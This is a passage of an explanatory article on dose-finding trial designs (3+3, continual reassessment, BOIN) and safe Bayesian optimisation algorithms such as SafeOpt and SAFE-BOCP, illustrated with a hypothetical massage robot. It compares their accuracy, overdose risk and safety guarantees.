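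To find the cause of the variation, researchers reran the trial with the same 32 simulated patients, each with a fixed tolerance for the drug, and changed only the order in which they entered. The results varied about as much as before, so most of the variation came from the order of entry.

The massage company can see this by comparing two orders in which the same nine customers might arrive. Suppose one customer would stop the robot at any pressure and the other eight are comfortable up to level 3. If the sensitive customer is in the third cohort, the company has reached level 3 by then and gives the tenth customer level 3. If she is in the first cohort, the company repeats level 1, then gives both the third cohort and the tenth customer level 2.

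Oron and Hoff blame the rule of giving everyone the level that currently looks best. After a handful of results, one more cohort usually changes the estimates too little to move the trial to another level. By the eighth cohort, about half of their simulated trials had given the same level five times in a row, and the trials that settled early were no more likely to be at the right level. A team that takes repeated assignments to one level for convergence may stop too soon.

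In Oron and Hoff's simulations, a simpler design that goes up or down after each cohort varied much less than continual reassessment and found the MTD about as often. It gave fewer patients the MTD on average, because it keeps moving between neighbouring levels. Continual reassessment aims to give each patient the best current guess, but that guess can be wrong for a long time. Oron and Hoff recommend at least five or six patients per level, so a trial with five levels would need at least 25 to 30. A robot company can probably meet this standard more easily than a cancer clinic.

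### Can doctors see what it will do?

Supporters of the method answer the black-box complaint by pointing out that a team can work out the next decisions in advance. Wheeler and colleagues describe *dose transition pathways*, which list the level that the model would choose after every possible result in the next few cohorts. The massage company could draw up this list after its first nine customers:

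| Stops among the next three customers at level 3 | New estimate for level 3 | Next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% | 4 |
| 1 | 23.4% | 3 |
| 2 | 31.3% | 2 |
| 3 | 38.3% | 1 |

This list is as easy to read as the 3+3 rule. If a team dislikes a row, it can change the skeleton, the prior or the safeguards before anyone is at risk. But the list grows quickly with the number of cohorts, so teams still need simulations to judge a whole trial.

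Wheeler and colleagues also stress that the model only makes recommendations, which a committee of doctors and researchers can overrule. This worked well in the leukaemia trial, where the investigators refused the jump to the highest dose. But people can also overrule the model in the riskier direction. In the prostate cancer trial by Mathew and colleagues, which had a target rate of 30%, the researchers recommended level 3, although Oron and Hoff calculate that the model's final estimates were 28% for level 2 and 43% for level 3.

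## How does the Bayesian optimal interval design work, and which design performs best?

The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, is almost as simple to run as the 3+3 rule, but it lets researchers choose a target rate of harm. They divide the number of harm events at the current level by the number of people who have tried it, then compare this rate with two fixed boundaries. If the rate is at or below the lower boundary, the next cohort gets the level above. If it is at or above the upper boundary, the next cohort gets the level below, and if it is between the two, the next cohort gets the same level. The trial starts at the lowest level and continues until a planned number of people have taken part.

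Liu and Yuan (2015) proposed the design in *Bayesian optimal interval designs for phase I clinical trials* and chose its boundaries to make wrong decisions as rare as possible.

### Where the boundaries come from

Liu and Yuan define a wrong decision using three possible harm rates for the current level. The trial should stay at that level if the rate equals the target φ, go up if it equals a lower rate φ₁, and go down if it equals a higher rate φ₂. The usual choices for φ₁ and φ₂ are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target, or 12% and 28% for the massage company's 20% target.

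*Bayesian Decision-optimal Interval Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes φ₁ and φ₂ as marking the smallest differences from the target that matter in practice, so nobody has to believe that the true rate is exactly the target, φ₁ or φ₂. Yuan and colleagues warn against setting φ₁ and φ₂ much closer to the target, because small trials can't detect such differences. They calculate that a trial with 30 patients on two doses has only a 7% chance of telling a 25% harm rate from a 35% one.

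If the three rates are equally likely at first, the best decision is the one that suits whichever rate makes the results most probable. With *m* harm events among *n* people, the probability of the results under a rate *p* is proportional to *p*ᵐ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. So the trial should go up when

φ₁ᵐ(1 − φ₁)ⁿ⁻ᵐ ≥ φᵐ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

Taking logarithms and dividing by *n* turns this into a condition on the observed rate, *m*/*n*. It must be at or below the lower boundary

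λ₁ = log[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] / log[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

Comparing φ₂ with φ in the same way gives the upper boundary

λ₂ = log[(1 − φ) / (1 − φ₂)] / log[φ₂(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ₂))]

For the massage company, these are

λ₁ = log(0.88 / 0.80) / log(0.176 / 0.096) = 0.0953 / 0.6061 = 0.157

λ₂ = log(0.80 / 0.72) / log(0.224 / 0.144) = 0.1054 / 0.4418 = 0.238

Neither formula depends on the number of people, so the same two boundaries apply at every level and throughout the trial. The company can print its decisions on a card. The last row is a separate safety rule, explained below.

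| Customers so far at this level | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go up if the number of stops is at most | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Go down if it is at least | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Drop the level if it is at least | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The card also works for numbers of customers in between, which helps when some don't answer the next-day question about pain. One stop among four customers (25%) means going down, and one among five (20%) means staying.

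Even the optimal design often makes wrong decisions. Averaged over the three imagined rates, the company makes the right decision 44% of the time after three customers at a level and 52% of the time after 12, compared with 33% if it picked at random. After the first three customers at a level, the company can't decide to stay, because it goes up if there are no stops and down if there are any. So its first decision at level 3, the true MTD, is bound to be wrong, and it needs further visits to settle there.

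Statisticians at the FDA found some technical errors in the 2015 derivation. As Gao, Fernandes and Klein report in *Statistical Review and Evaluation*, the corrected design lowers the dose only if the observed rate is above the upper boundary, not equal to it. This doesn't change the company's card, because a small group of customers can't produce a rate exactly equal to that boundary. The reviewers recommended designating the corrected design as fit for purpose when it gives the three rates equal starting probabilities. According to *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, this approval doesn't extend to BOIN12, a version that also scores benefit.

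### Three responses to one stop

Suppose again that nobody stops at level 1 or 2, and that one of the first three customers at level 3 does. The three designs then give different instructions:

| Design | What it considers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 rule | One stop among three at level 3 | Three more customers get level 3 |
| Continual reassessment | All nine results and the skeleton, which give an estimate of 19.5% for level 3 | The company stays at level 3 |
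| BOIN | An observed rate of 33% at level 3, above the boundary of 23.8% | The company goes down to level 2 |

BOIN doesn't use data from the six customers at the lower levels. The chance of exactly one stop among three customers is 28% if the true rate is 12%, 38% if it is 20%, and 44% if it is 28%. The evidence that level 3 is too high is weak, but slightly stronger than the evidence for either alternative, so the company moves down to level 2.

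In continual reassessment, the six good results count as evidence that the robot is fairly gentle in general. The method also starts from a skeleton that puts level 3 at exactly 20%, and one stop is too little evidence to overturn that guess. This helps if the skeleton is roughly right, but BOIN doesn't depend on a good guess.

The 3+3 rule treats one stop among three customers as inconclusive, whatever the target. If one of the next three also stops, the rule ends the trial and recommends level 2, while continual reassessment stays at level 3.

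With a 30% target, BOIN's boundaries would be 23.6% and 35.8%, so it would also stay at the current dose. Yuan and colleagues point out that its decisions after three patients then match those of the 3+3 rule. The two designs differ at 20% because the company's target is stricter.

The company can reverse a decision to go down after a single stop. If three more customers at level 2 are fine, it returns to level 3 and combines the new results at that level with the old ones. In the meantime, a few people get a weaker massage than they could have tolerated.

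### Dropping a level and choosing the MTD

Gao and colleagues describe how BOIN permanently drops a level, and every level above it, once at least three people have tried it and the probability that its harm rate exceeds the target is over 95%. The calculation starts by assuming that every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the lowest level is dropped, the trial ends.

For the massage company, two stops among the first three customers are enough to close a level, because they give a 97% probability that its true stop rate is above the 20% target. One stop among three gives a probability of only 82%. The rule protects later customers from level 5, where half of all first cohorts would trigger it. But it can also permanently close the right level. At level 3, where the true rate is 20%, two or more of the first three customers would stop in 10% of cases.

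At the end of the trial, BOIN finally combines results from different levels, using isotonic regression. Suppose the company has 30 customers. After the stop at level 3 it goes down, spends a long time at level 2, returns to level 3 and reaches level 4 just before the end:

| Pressure level | Stops / customers | Observed rate | Rate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 3 | 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | 2 / 15 | 13% | about 13% |
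| 3 | 1 / 9 | 11% | about 13% |
| 4 | 1 / 3 | 33% | about 33% |

If harm never decreases with pressure, level 3 can't be safer than level 2. BOIN therefore replaces their two observed rates with a weighted average, giving more weight to the more precise estimate. The pooled rate of 13% is closer to the 20% target than level 4's rate. Levels 2 and 3 are tied at this rate, and because it is below the target, the design picks level 3, the higher of the two. If a tied rate were above the target, the design would pick the lower level.

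The estimate for level 4 still depends on three customers. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025) keeps BOIN's decisions during the trial but replaces the final pooling with a harm curve fitted to all the levels. In simulations, this improved the accuracy of the final choice by about 6% on average and by more than 10% in some scenarios. A company could do the same without making the robot's step-by-step decisions harder to check.

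### Why a search for the limit has to go past it

In a hypothetical example, a gentle robot and a rough robot both have stop rates of 5%, 10% and 15% at the first three levels. At level 4, the gentle robot has a stop rate of 20% and the rough one has a rate of 40%. With a 20% target, the right choice is level 4 for the gentle robot and level 3 for the rough one.

A trial that never uses level 4 cannot distinguish the two robots. It can estimate level 4 by extending the curve upwards from the lower levels, as continual reassessment does, but the same results produce the same estimate for either robot. Its recommendation will therefore be wrong for one of them. To choose correctly for both, the trial has to include level 4, and every customer who tries that level on the rough robot has an overshoot.

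One cohort isn't enough to tell the rough robot from the gentle one either. After three customers at level 4, BOIN would move down a level 78% of the time with the rough robot, but also 49% of the time with the gentle one. The company needs more customers at level 4, which means more overshoot if the robot is rough.

Designers who want less overdosing can use a stricter version of BOIN from Yuan and colleagues, which sets φ₂ at 1.2 times the target. For a 20% target, this lowers the upper boundary from 23.8% to 21.9%, so the massage company would go down a level after two stops among nine customers instead of staying at the same one. Yuan and colleagues warn that the stricter version may make the trial less accurate and give fewer patients the MTD. They also see the 3+3 rule as an example of caution that reduces accuracy.

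### Which design finds the right level most often?

Yuan and colleagues compared BOIN with the 3+3 rule in simulated trials with five dose levels and 30 patients. They used four target rates (15, 20, 25 and 30%), with 16 harm curves for each, and ran 10,000 trials per curve. At a 25% target, BOIN's chance of finding the MTD was mostly 12 to 16 percentage points higher. When the MTD was the highest level, BOIN found it almost three times as often, because the 3+3 rule tends to stop before reaching it.

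The 3+3 rule generally did better at avoiding overdoses at the 25% and 30% targets. Yuan and colleagues measured this by the share of trials in which more than 60% or 80% of patients received a dose above the MTD. They argue that this share matters more than the average number of overdosed patients, because a real trial happens only once. This is also a sensible way for a company to measure risk, because an average can look acceptable even if one launch in ten goes badly wrong for most customers.

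The comparison gave BOIN two advantages. Patients were treated one at a time under BOIN, so the level could change after each result, while the 3+3 rule used cohorts of three. BOIN also used the results from all 30 patients. When the 3+3 rule ended early, the remaining patients received the selected level, but their results couldn't change the selection. Both differences reflect how people would use the designs, but part of BOIN's lead comes from having more information. A company can get some of that benefit from any design that keeps using new results to adjust the level after picking one.

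A broader study by Zhou, Yuan and Nie (2018), which Gao and colleagues summarise, used 1,000 randomly generated harm curves and 2,000 trials for each. The trials had six levels, 36 patients, cohorts of three and a target of 25%. They included overdose control and the Bayesian logistic regression model, which fits a harm curve with two adjustable numbers and also limits the chance of an overdose. The results show the trade-off fairly clearly:

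| Design | Finds the MTD, compared with the 3+3 rule | Gives patients levels with a harm rate of 33% or more, compared with the 3+3 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Continual reassessment | about 15–20% more | no less |
| BOIN | about 15–20% more | no less |
| Overdose control | about the same | less |
| Bayesian logistic regression model | about 5–10% less | least of all the designs |

No design was best in both columns. BOIN and continual reassessment were about equally accurate, although continual reassessment treated more patients at the MTD. The two designs with a cap on overdosing were safer, but they were more likely than the 3+3 rule to treat fewer than six patients at the MTD. The right choice therefore depends on how harmful an overshoot would be. The massage company has far more customers than a phase I trial has patients, so it could probably use a cautious design and run a longer trial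 to recover some of the lost accuracy.

In this study, BOIN gave more than half the patients a level above the MTD less often than the 3+3 rule did, which complicates the earlier finding about overdosing. The two studies rank the designs differently even though they share a target rate and an author. One possible reason is that BOIN used cohorts of three in the later study. With a 25% target, it then goes down whenever one of the first three patients at a level has a harm event, so it climbs more slowly than the 3+3 rule.

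### What the newer designs would have changed in real trials

Simulations can show how often a design is right because the researchers choose the true harm rates. Silva, Yap and colleagues (2021), in *Would the Recommended Dose Have Been Different Using Novel Dose-Finding Designs?*, instead reanalysed 22 published cancer trials that had used the 3+3 rule. They first applied the newer designs' methods for choosing the final dose, with a target harm rate of 25%. BOIN chose the same dose as the original researchers in 14 trials and the next higher dose in eight. Continual reassessment chose the same dose in 12 trials, one dose higher in nine and one dose lower in one.

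In the eight trials where both designs chose a higher dose than the original researchers did, the share of patients who had a harm event at that dose ranged from 18% to 40%. At the researchers' dose, the rate was never above one in six and was zero in most of these trials. In a trial of the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin, for example, one of 12 patients had a harm event at the published MTD. Both designs chose the next higher dose, where three of 12 patients had one, exactly the 25% target.

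Silva and colleagues then replayed the trials from the beginning, using each design to set the doses. Again, the newer designs usually went one dose higher in eight of the 22 trials. But the original trials didn't always have enough patients at the doses needed, so the researchers had to simulate the missing results. Simulated results made up about half the data for continual reassessment and about a quarter for BOIN.

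This is good evidence that the choice of design changes the recommended dose in real trials, and that the 3+3 rule tends to choose doses with harm rates well below a 25% target. It is weaker evidence that the newer designs are right, because nobody knows the true MTDs. If a team wanted a harm rate of at most one in six, the original doses would look better than the new ones.

The replay also showed that BOIN, with a 25% target and cohorts of three, sometimes raised the dose so slowly that few patients reached the higher doses. Silva and colleagues recommend either a 30% target or a setting that makes BOIN follow the 3+3 rule's early decisions. For a massage robot, a faster trial alone would not justify a higher target. Testing one customer at a time until the first stop, as Yuan and colleagues suggest for drug trials, would save time without changing the target.

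### Who ran the simulations?

The developers of a design often test it themselves. Yuan, who helped invent BOIN, is an author of both large simulation studies above, and he and a colleague submitted the second to the FDA. Gao and colleagues accept that BOIN generally performed well, but caution that the results depend on the scenarios and settings, and that other designs may have performed well too.

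The set-up of a comparison can affect which design looks safer, as a dispute about the modified toxicity probability interval design shows. This design also compares results with an acceptable range, but uses a different formula. Ji, who had helped to develop it, reported with Wang in 2013 that it was safer than the 3+3 rule. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. Of the three designs they tested, it had the highest risk of overdosing. They attribute the disagreement to the number of patients. Ji and Wang had given the design only as many patients as the 3+3 rule uses on average, which was about 14 in one scenario, so it rarely reached the dangerous doses.

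Comparisons by outsiders are therefore especially useful. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, of Boston University and Pfizer, simulated 10,000 trials for each combination of eleven designs and three harm curves, with a target harm rate of about 20%. BOIN, continual reassessment and overdose control were among the designs that gave the largest shares of patients the MTD, and each had a reasonably high chance of finding it. A simple rule with cohorts of five was just as accurate on two of the three curves, but needed more patients. These results support the claim that the newer designs work well, but they don't show that BOIN is the best of them.

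Newer studies haven't produced a clear winner either. *BE-BOIN* compares versions of BOIN and continual reassessment that can also handle late side effects, in trials with roughly 70 to 80 patients. On average, the BOIN version found the MTD in 55.4% of trials and the continual reassessment version in 52.0%, and the latter overdosed 3.9 more patients per trial. But when the highest dose was the MTD, the continual reassessment version found it 86.9% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the BOIN version. The continual reassessment version escalated doses more readily, which helped it find the MTD in that scenario but harmed patients in others.

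Designs that also score benefit show a similar pattern. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Operating Characteristics of Current Early Phase Dose Finding Designs with Toxicity*, compared seven of them and found that the ranking depended on the shape of the curves and the measure of success. *Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026) tested three such designs on drug combinations. When every combination was unsafe, a cautious rule-based design rejected them all in 94.5% of trials, a model-based design in 39.1%, and a relative of BOIN in 18.4%. But the cautious design also often rejected every combination when some were acceptable. A company that isn't sure whether even its gentlest setting is safe should simulate both cases before it picks a design.

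## How does safe Bayesian optimisation search without crossing a limit?

Safe Bayesian optimisation is a family of machine-learning algorithms that search for a system's best setting while trying never to use one that breaks a safety limit. The trial designs described so far accept that some people will get too high a level and try to keep that number low. A safe optimiser tries a new level only if even a pessimistic prediction for it is within the limit. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known of these algorithms.

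### Predicting a level that nobody has tried

Continual reassessment predicts the harm at untried levels from a curve with one adjustable number. Safe optimisers usually use a *Gaussian process* instead, which doesn't fix the shape of the curve. It assumes that similar levels have similar results, and the designers specify how similar. It calculates a predicted value and a standard deviation for every level, tried or untried, from the results so far.

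Suppose a customer of the massage company scores the discomfort of each massage from 0 to 10, and the company sets a limit of 6. Before the first massage, the company expects a score of 5 at every pressure level, with a standard deviation of 2, and assumes a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring levels. Under a common formula, the squared-exponential kernel, the correlation between two levels *d* steps apart is 0.9 to the power *d*², which is 0.66 for two steps, 0.39 for three and 0.19 for four. For simplicity, suppose also that the customer always gives the same score to the same pressure, so there is no noise.

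The customer tries level 1 and gives it a 2, three points less than the company expected. For a level whose correlation with level 1 is ρ, the model now gives

predicted score = 5 + ρ × (2 − 5)

standard deviation = 2 × √(1 − ρ²)

For level 2, the prediction is 2.3 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The company adds two standard deviations to the prediction and gets an upper bound of 4.0, so it may try level 2. For level 3, the prediction is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, which gives an upper bound of 6.05. This is just over the limit, so the company can't try level 3 yet.

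With several results, the same calculation needs matrices. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, give the standard formulas, which for a prior mean *m* are

μ(*x*) = *m* + **k**(*x*)ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

*s*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**(*x*)ᵀ(**K** + σ²**I**)⁻¹**k**(*x*)

Here **y** lists the scores so far, **K** holds the covariances between the levels already tried, **k**(*x*) holds the covariances between those levels and level *x*, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the customer next gives level 2 a score of 3, the upper bound for level 3 falls to 5.2, so the company may try that level. The bound for level 4 is still 7.3.

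Real scores vary from day to day. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the same two scores would give a bound of 5.9 for level 3, which is barely within the limit.

### How SafeOpt chooses the next level

To start SafeOpt, the company has to know from another source that at least one level is safe. Before the first massage, the upper bound is 9 at every level, so no level qualifies as safe under the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in robotics, a safe but poor starting point often comes from a simulation or expert knowledge.

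After each trial, SafeOpt updates the model and sorts the levels:

- The *safe set* contains the levels that the model puts within the limit even on a pessimistic prediction.
- The *expanders* are the safe levels where a good result could add a new level to the safe set.
- The *potential maximisers* are the safe levels that could still be the best, because their most optimistic value is at least as high as the best pessimistic value of any safe level.

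SafeOpt then tries the expander or potential maximiser whose predicted value is most uncertain. It switches between enlarging the safe set and looking for the best level inside it.

If the customer gives levels 1, 2 and 3 scores of 2, 3 and 4, the upper bounds change like this:

| Pressure level | Before any massage | After level 1 scores 2 | After level 2 scores 3 | After level 3 scores 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
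| 1 | 9.0 | 2 (tried) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 3 (tried) | 3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 6.05 | 5.2 | 4 (tried) |
| 4 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 6.8 |

The bound for level 5 rises slightly in the third column because level 2 was less comfortable than the model had predicted. SafeOpt itself keeps the lower of the old and new bounds, so the bound would stay at 8.4.

In the original SafeOpt, a single curve represents both reward and safety, and a setting is unsafe if its reward is too low. This suits film recommendations, where the harm is recommending a film the user dislikes. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded ratings and set the limit at the average rating. For one user, who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, an optimiser without a safety limit recommended as its fourth film *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the limit. The user had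 rated all of SafeOpt's first four films above the limit.

For a massage, the company needs separate curves for liking and discomfort. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to use one model for the reward and others for the safety limits. Suppose the customer also rates how much they like each massage, and the company models these ratings with the same prior mean, standard deviation and correlations. Level 1 gets a 6 and level 2 a 7. The model's range for level 3's liking is 6.4 to 8.5, so level 3 could be the best. It is also the only expander, and SafeOpt tries it.

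The customer gives level 3 a 6.5. The model now predicts that they would give level 4 at most 5.8 and level 5 at most 5.9, so the company can be fairly confident that level 2 is the best. SafeOpt still tries level 4, because a good discomfort score there could add level 5 to the safe set. The customer therefore gets a stronger massage that the model predicts they will like less. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention a later algorithm, by Turchetta and colleagues, that tests whether a setting is safe only when the search for the best one requires it. That algorithm seems better suited to learning a preference.

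### StageOpt maps the safe levels first

StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), splits the search into two phases. It first tries only expanders until the safe set stops growing or the phase runs out of trials. It then looks for the best setting inside the safe set, using any standard optimiser. In simulations, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached the best setting sooner.

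One advantage of having two phases is that a clinic can ask a patient only about comfort in the first phase and measure the benefit later. The second phase can also use comparisons instead of scores. Sui and colleagues used this version in 564 trials of spinal stimulation with one paralysed patient and report no unsafe settings.

The first phase ignores how much customers like the massage, which is a drawback for a massage company. It takes every customer to the highest level the model allows, including those who would have been happiest at level 1. In the simulations, this phase could use up to 80 of the 100 trials.

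### Using the assumption that more is never safer

Neither algorithm can find a safe level if the only way to it leads through unsafe ones. For example, a chatbot user might like a cool tone and a very warm one but find the tones in between patronising. SafeOpt would start at the cool end and never reach the very warm tone. Its guarantee therefore covers only the best level it can reach by safe steps.

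This problem disappears if harm changes continuously and never decreases with the level (Losalka and Scarlett's monotonicity assumption, described in the first section), because every safe level can then be reached from zero. For each combination of the other variables, such as a patient's characteristics or a region of the body, their algorithm, M-SafeUCB, finds the highest level at which the upper bound on harm equals the limit. It then tries whichever of these candidates the model is most uncertain about. It doesn't need to calculate expanders, because the candidates are already at the edge of the permitted range.

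M-SafeUCB can therefore climb quickly. If the massage robot had a continuous dial instead of five steps, the algorithm would go from level 1 straight to about 2.97, where the upper bound reaches 6.

Clinical trials were one of the motivations for M-SafeUCB, and Losalka and Scarlett tested it on a simulated trial. They calculated toxicity as 1/(1 + *e*^(−5*da*)), where *d* is the dose and *a* is the patient's age on a scale from 0 to 2, and set the limit at 0.9. The highest permitted dose is therefore 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. M-SafeUCB found this boundary almost exactly without trying an unsafe dose. But SafeOpt also stayed within the limit and found the boundary about as well, so the test doesn't show that M-SafeUCB is safer. The formula is also an unrealistic model of a drug, because it gives a toxicity of 0.5 at a dose of zero.

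M-SafeUCB scores each choice by how far it is below the limit, so it treats the highest safe level as the best one. If people like a lower level best, the algorithm can still be used to find the limit, and another optimiser can then search the safe range, as Losalka and Scarlett suggest. This two-step approach is much like StageOpt's.

M-SafeUCB and SafeOpt rely on smooth curves. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, keeps the monotonicity assumption but allows sudden jumps. The model adds up 200 small decision trees, each dividing the dose range into steps. One version forces every tree to rise with dose, while the other fits the trees freely and then replaces the result with the nearest curve that never falls. Lee chooses doses using escalation with overdose control, with a cap of 5%.

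Lee simulated trials with 45 patients on seven toxicity curves. One of the two tree models had the smallest average error on four of the curves, and simpler models had the smallest on the other three. On an exponential curve, the version with freely fitted trees had an average error of 1.1% and 0.7 harm events per trial, while a straight-line model had an average error of 10% and 5.7 harm events. The straight-line model was the most accurate when the toxicity curve was a straight line.

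The trial rules limited how far any model could overshoot, though. Each trial started at a dose of 6, and the dose could rise by at most 3.5 after each cohort of three and could never fall. The highest dose a trial could reach was 55, and the true MTD was 50, so no trial could end more than 10% too high. A trial that raised the dose by the maximum every time would end 10% too high, which matches the straight-line model's error. A massage robot should limit increases in the same way, but it should also allow decreases.

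### What the guarantee says

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, say 95%, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting during the run and, after enough trials, finds a setting close to the best reachable one. The 95% is a probability over random measurement error, with the true curve held fixed. It doesn't mean that 95% of customers or possible curves are safe.

The proof assumes that the starting set is safe, that the measurement errors behave as described, and that the true curve is at least as smooth as the designers said. The smoothness assumption causes the most trouble. Smoothness is measured by the *RKHS norm*, which is higher for curves that change in ways the kernel makes unlikely. The designers have to set an upper bound on this norm before the first trial. Without noise, the number of standard deviations in the safety margin has to be at least as large as the norm.

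The massage example shows what happens if the bound is wrong. A curve that continues smoothly from scores of 2, 3 and 4 has a norm of about 1.7, so a margin of two standard deviations is enough. But if the true score at level 4 is 7, the norm is at least 7.1 and the company's upper bound of 5.3 is too low. The customer then gets a massage above the limit, which the company could not have foreseen from the first three scores.

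A margin of 7.1 standard deviations would prevent this overshoot. But with any margin above 4.2, the bound for level 2 after the first massage exceeds 6, so the robot would never leave level 1. *PACSBO* (2024) explains more generally that too high a bound on the norm makes the search overly cautious, while too low a bound can make it unsafe.

Better mathematics can't remove this problem, because a safe optimiser also can't distinguish the gentle robot from the rough one in the previous section without trying level 4. It is guaranteed to find the gentle robot's best level without overshoot only if its smoothness assumption has already ruled out the rough robot.

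### How often the guarantee fails in practice

The original formula for the safety margin gives one too wide to be useful to the massage company. For scores with an error of at most one point and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is more than 80 standard deviations at the first trial. Researchers have since found formulas that give much smaller margins. The best one in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.0 plus the bound on the norm, or about 4.7 for the smooth curve, which would still keep the robot at level 1.

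Programmers have therefore usually picked a fixed margin of two, three or four standard deviations. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used such a shortcut and so lost the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes the same criticism of most such algorithms.

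Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters by generating 100 random curves and 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. With a margin of two standard deviations, the true curve left the predicted range somewhere in 27% of cases on average, though the rate varied widely between curves. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one curve, from random safe starting points, and it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. The conditions were fairly favourable, because SafeOpt had the right kernel and a correct limit on the steepness of the curve. Results from one curve don't establish how often SafeOpt fails in general, but they show that a margin of two standard deviations doesn't guarantee a 95% chance of staying safe over a whole run.

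One response is to estimate the norm from the data, as *PACSBO* does. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. But the data can't show a jump at level 4 until someone tries that level, so these methods need assumptions of their own.

Fiedler and colleagues instead propose LoSBO, an algorithm that needs only an upper limit on how fast the curve can change. Suppose the company is sure that discomfort rises by at most three points per level. After a score of 2 at level 1, discomfort at level 2 can't exceed 5, so the robot may try it. After a 3 at level 2, level 3 can't exceed 6. After a 4 at level 3, level 4 could reach 7, so the robot stops at level 3 and avoids the overshoot. If the company had assumed at most two points per level, it would have permitted level 4 and been wrong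 again.

A massage therapist can probably judge "three points per level" much better than they could judge an RKHS norm, so this assumption is easier to check, but it is still an assumption. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a steepness limit is not trivial in practice either. Estimating it by experiment doesn't solve the problem, because the experiments would also have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while these algorithms depend on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm.

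### Limiting the share of violations instead

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, a method that allows some unsafe trials but keeps their share over the whole run below a rate that the designers choose, such as 20%. If the measurements have no noise, this guarantee holds for a safety curve of any shape. The method still needs a safe starting point.

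The algorithm changes its safety margin in response to results. It keeps a running total that falls a little after every safe trial and rises a lot after every unsafe one, and a higher total means a larger margin. When the total reaches 1, the margin becomes infinite and the algorithm returns to its safe starting point and stays there until the total falls below 1. This return makes the guarantee possible, because the algorithm can always stop adding violations.

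Suppose the massage company plans 50 massages and accepts at most ten above the limit. It starts the total at 0.95, which gives a margin of about two standard deviations. With the update rate from Zhang and colleagues' main simulations, each massage within the limit lowers the total by 0.37 and each one above it raises the total by 1.63.

After the first score of 2 at level 1, the total is 0.58 and the margin shrinks to 0.8 standard deviations. The upper bound for level 4 is now 5.3, so the robot may try that level next. With the fixed margin, it could only have gone to level 2. If it does try level 4 and the customer gives a score of 7, the total rises to 2.2, and the next four massages are all at level 1.

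The method therefore limits the running total of violations, which good results lower. After 20 good massages in a row, for example, the rule would allow five bad ones before the robot retreats. It also counts a score of 6.1 and a score of 10 as one violation each. This is acceptable for disappointing films, but a company that used it for massage pressure would need a separate rule against severe discomfort.

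In a simulation with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run, although its target was zero. SAFE-BOCP stayed within its target of 30% and found a slightly better setting, at 97.5% of the best possible value compared with SafeOpt's 94.5%. With the right kernel and a correct bound on the norm, SafeOpt had no violations and found a setting almost as good as SAFE-BOCP's. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on how much the designers trust their model.

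Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on film ratings, counting any rating below 4 as unsafe. According to a summary by King's College London, where they work, SafeOpt failed to meet its safety requirement, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe films under control.

The conformal guarantee requires a stricter cutoff when scores are noisy. If a customer's score can be too low by chance, the algorithm may miss a violation, so it also counts scores somewhat below the limit as unsafe. For example, if the random error has a standard deviation of half a point and the company wants 90% confidence over 50 massages, the algorithm treats every score above about 4.6 as a violation of the limit of 6. The company also needs to know how large the errors can be, so the method isn't entirely free of assumptions.

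### A limit on every trial or an accepted rate of harm

A safe optimiser that is guaranteed not to violate its limit can still harm people. SafeOpt's limit applies to the true value of the curve at a level, not to each individual result. With a limit of 6, for example, SafeOpt counts a level with a true discomfort of 5.5 as safe, even though random error with a standard deviation of one point will put 31% of the scores at that level above 6.

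The company could instead let the curve represent the stop rate and set the limit at its target rate of 20%. SafeOpt would then try to avoid any overshoot to levels 4 and 5. But one in five customers at level 3 would still stop the robot. The company accepts this harm when it chooses the target, and the limit on every trial only rules out levels with a higher stop rate.

The designs also differ in what their error probabilities cover:

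| Method | What the designers set | What can still happen if the assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| BOIN | A target rate of harm | Some cohorts get a level above the MTD |
| Overdose control | A target rate, and a cap on the probability that each new dose is too high | Overdoses add up over many decisions |
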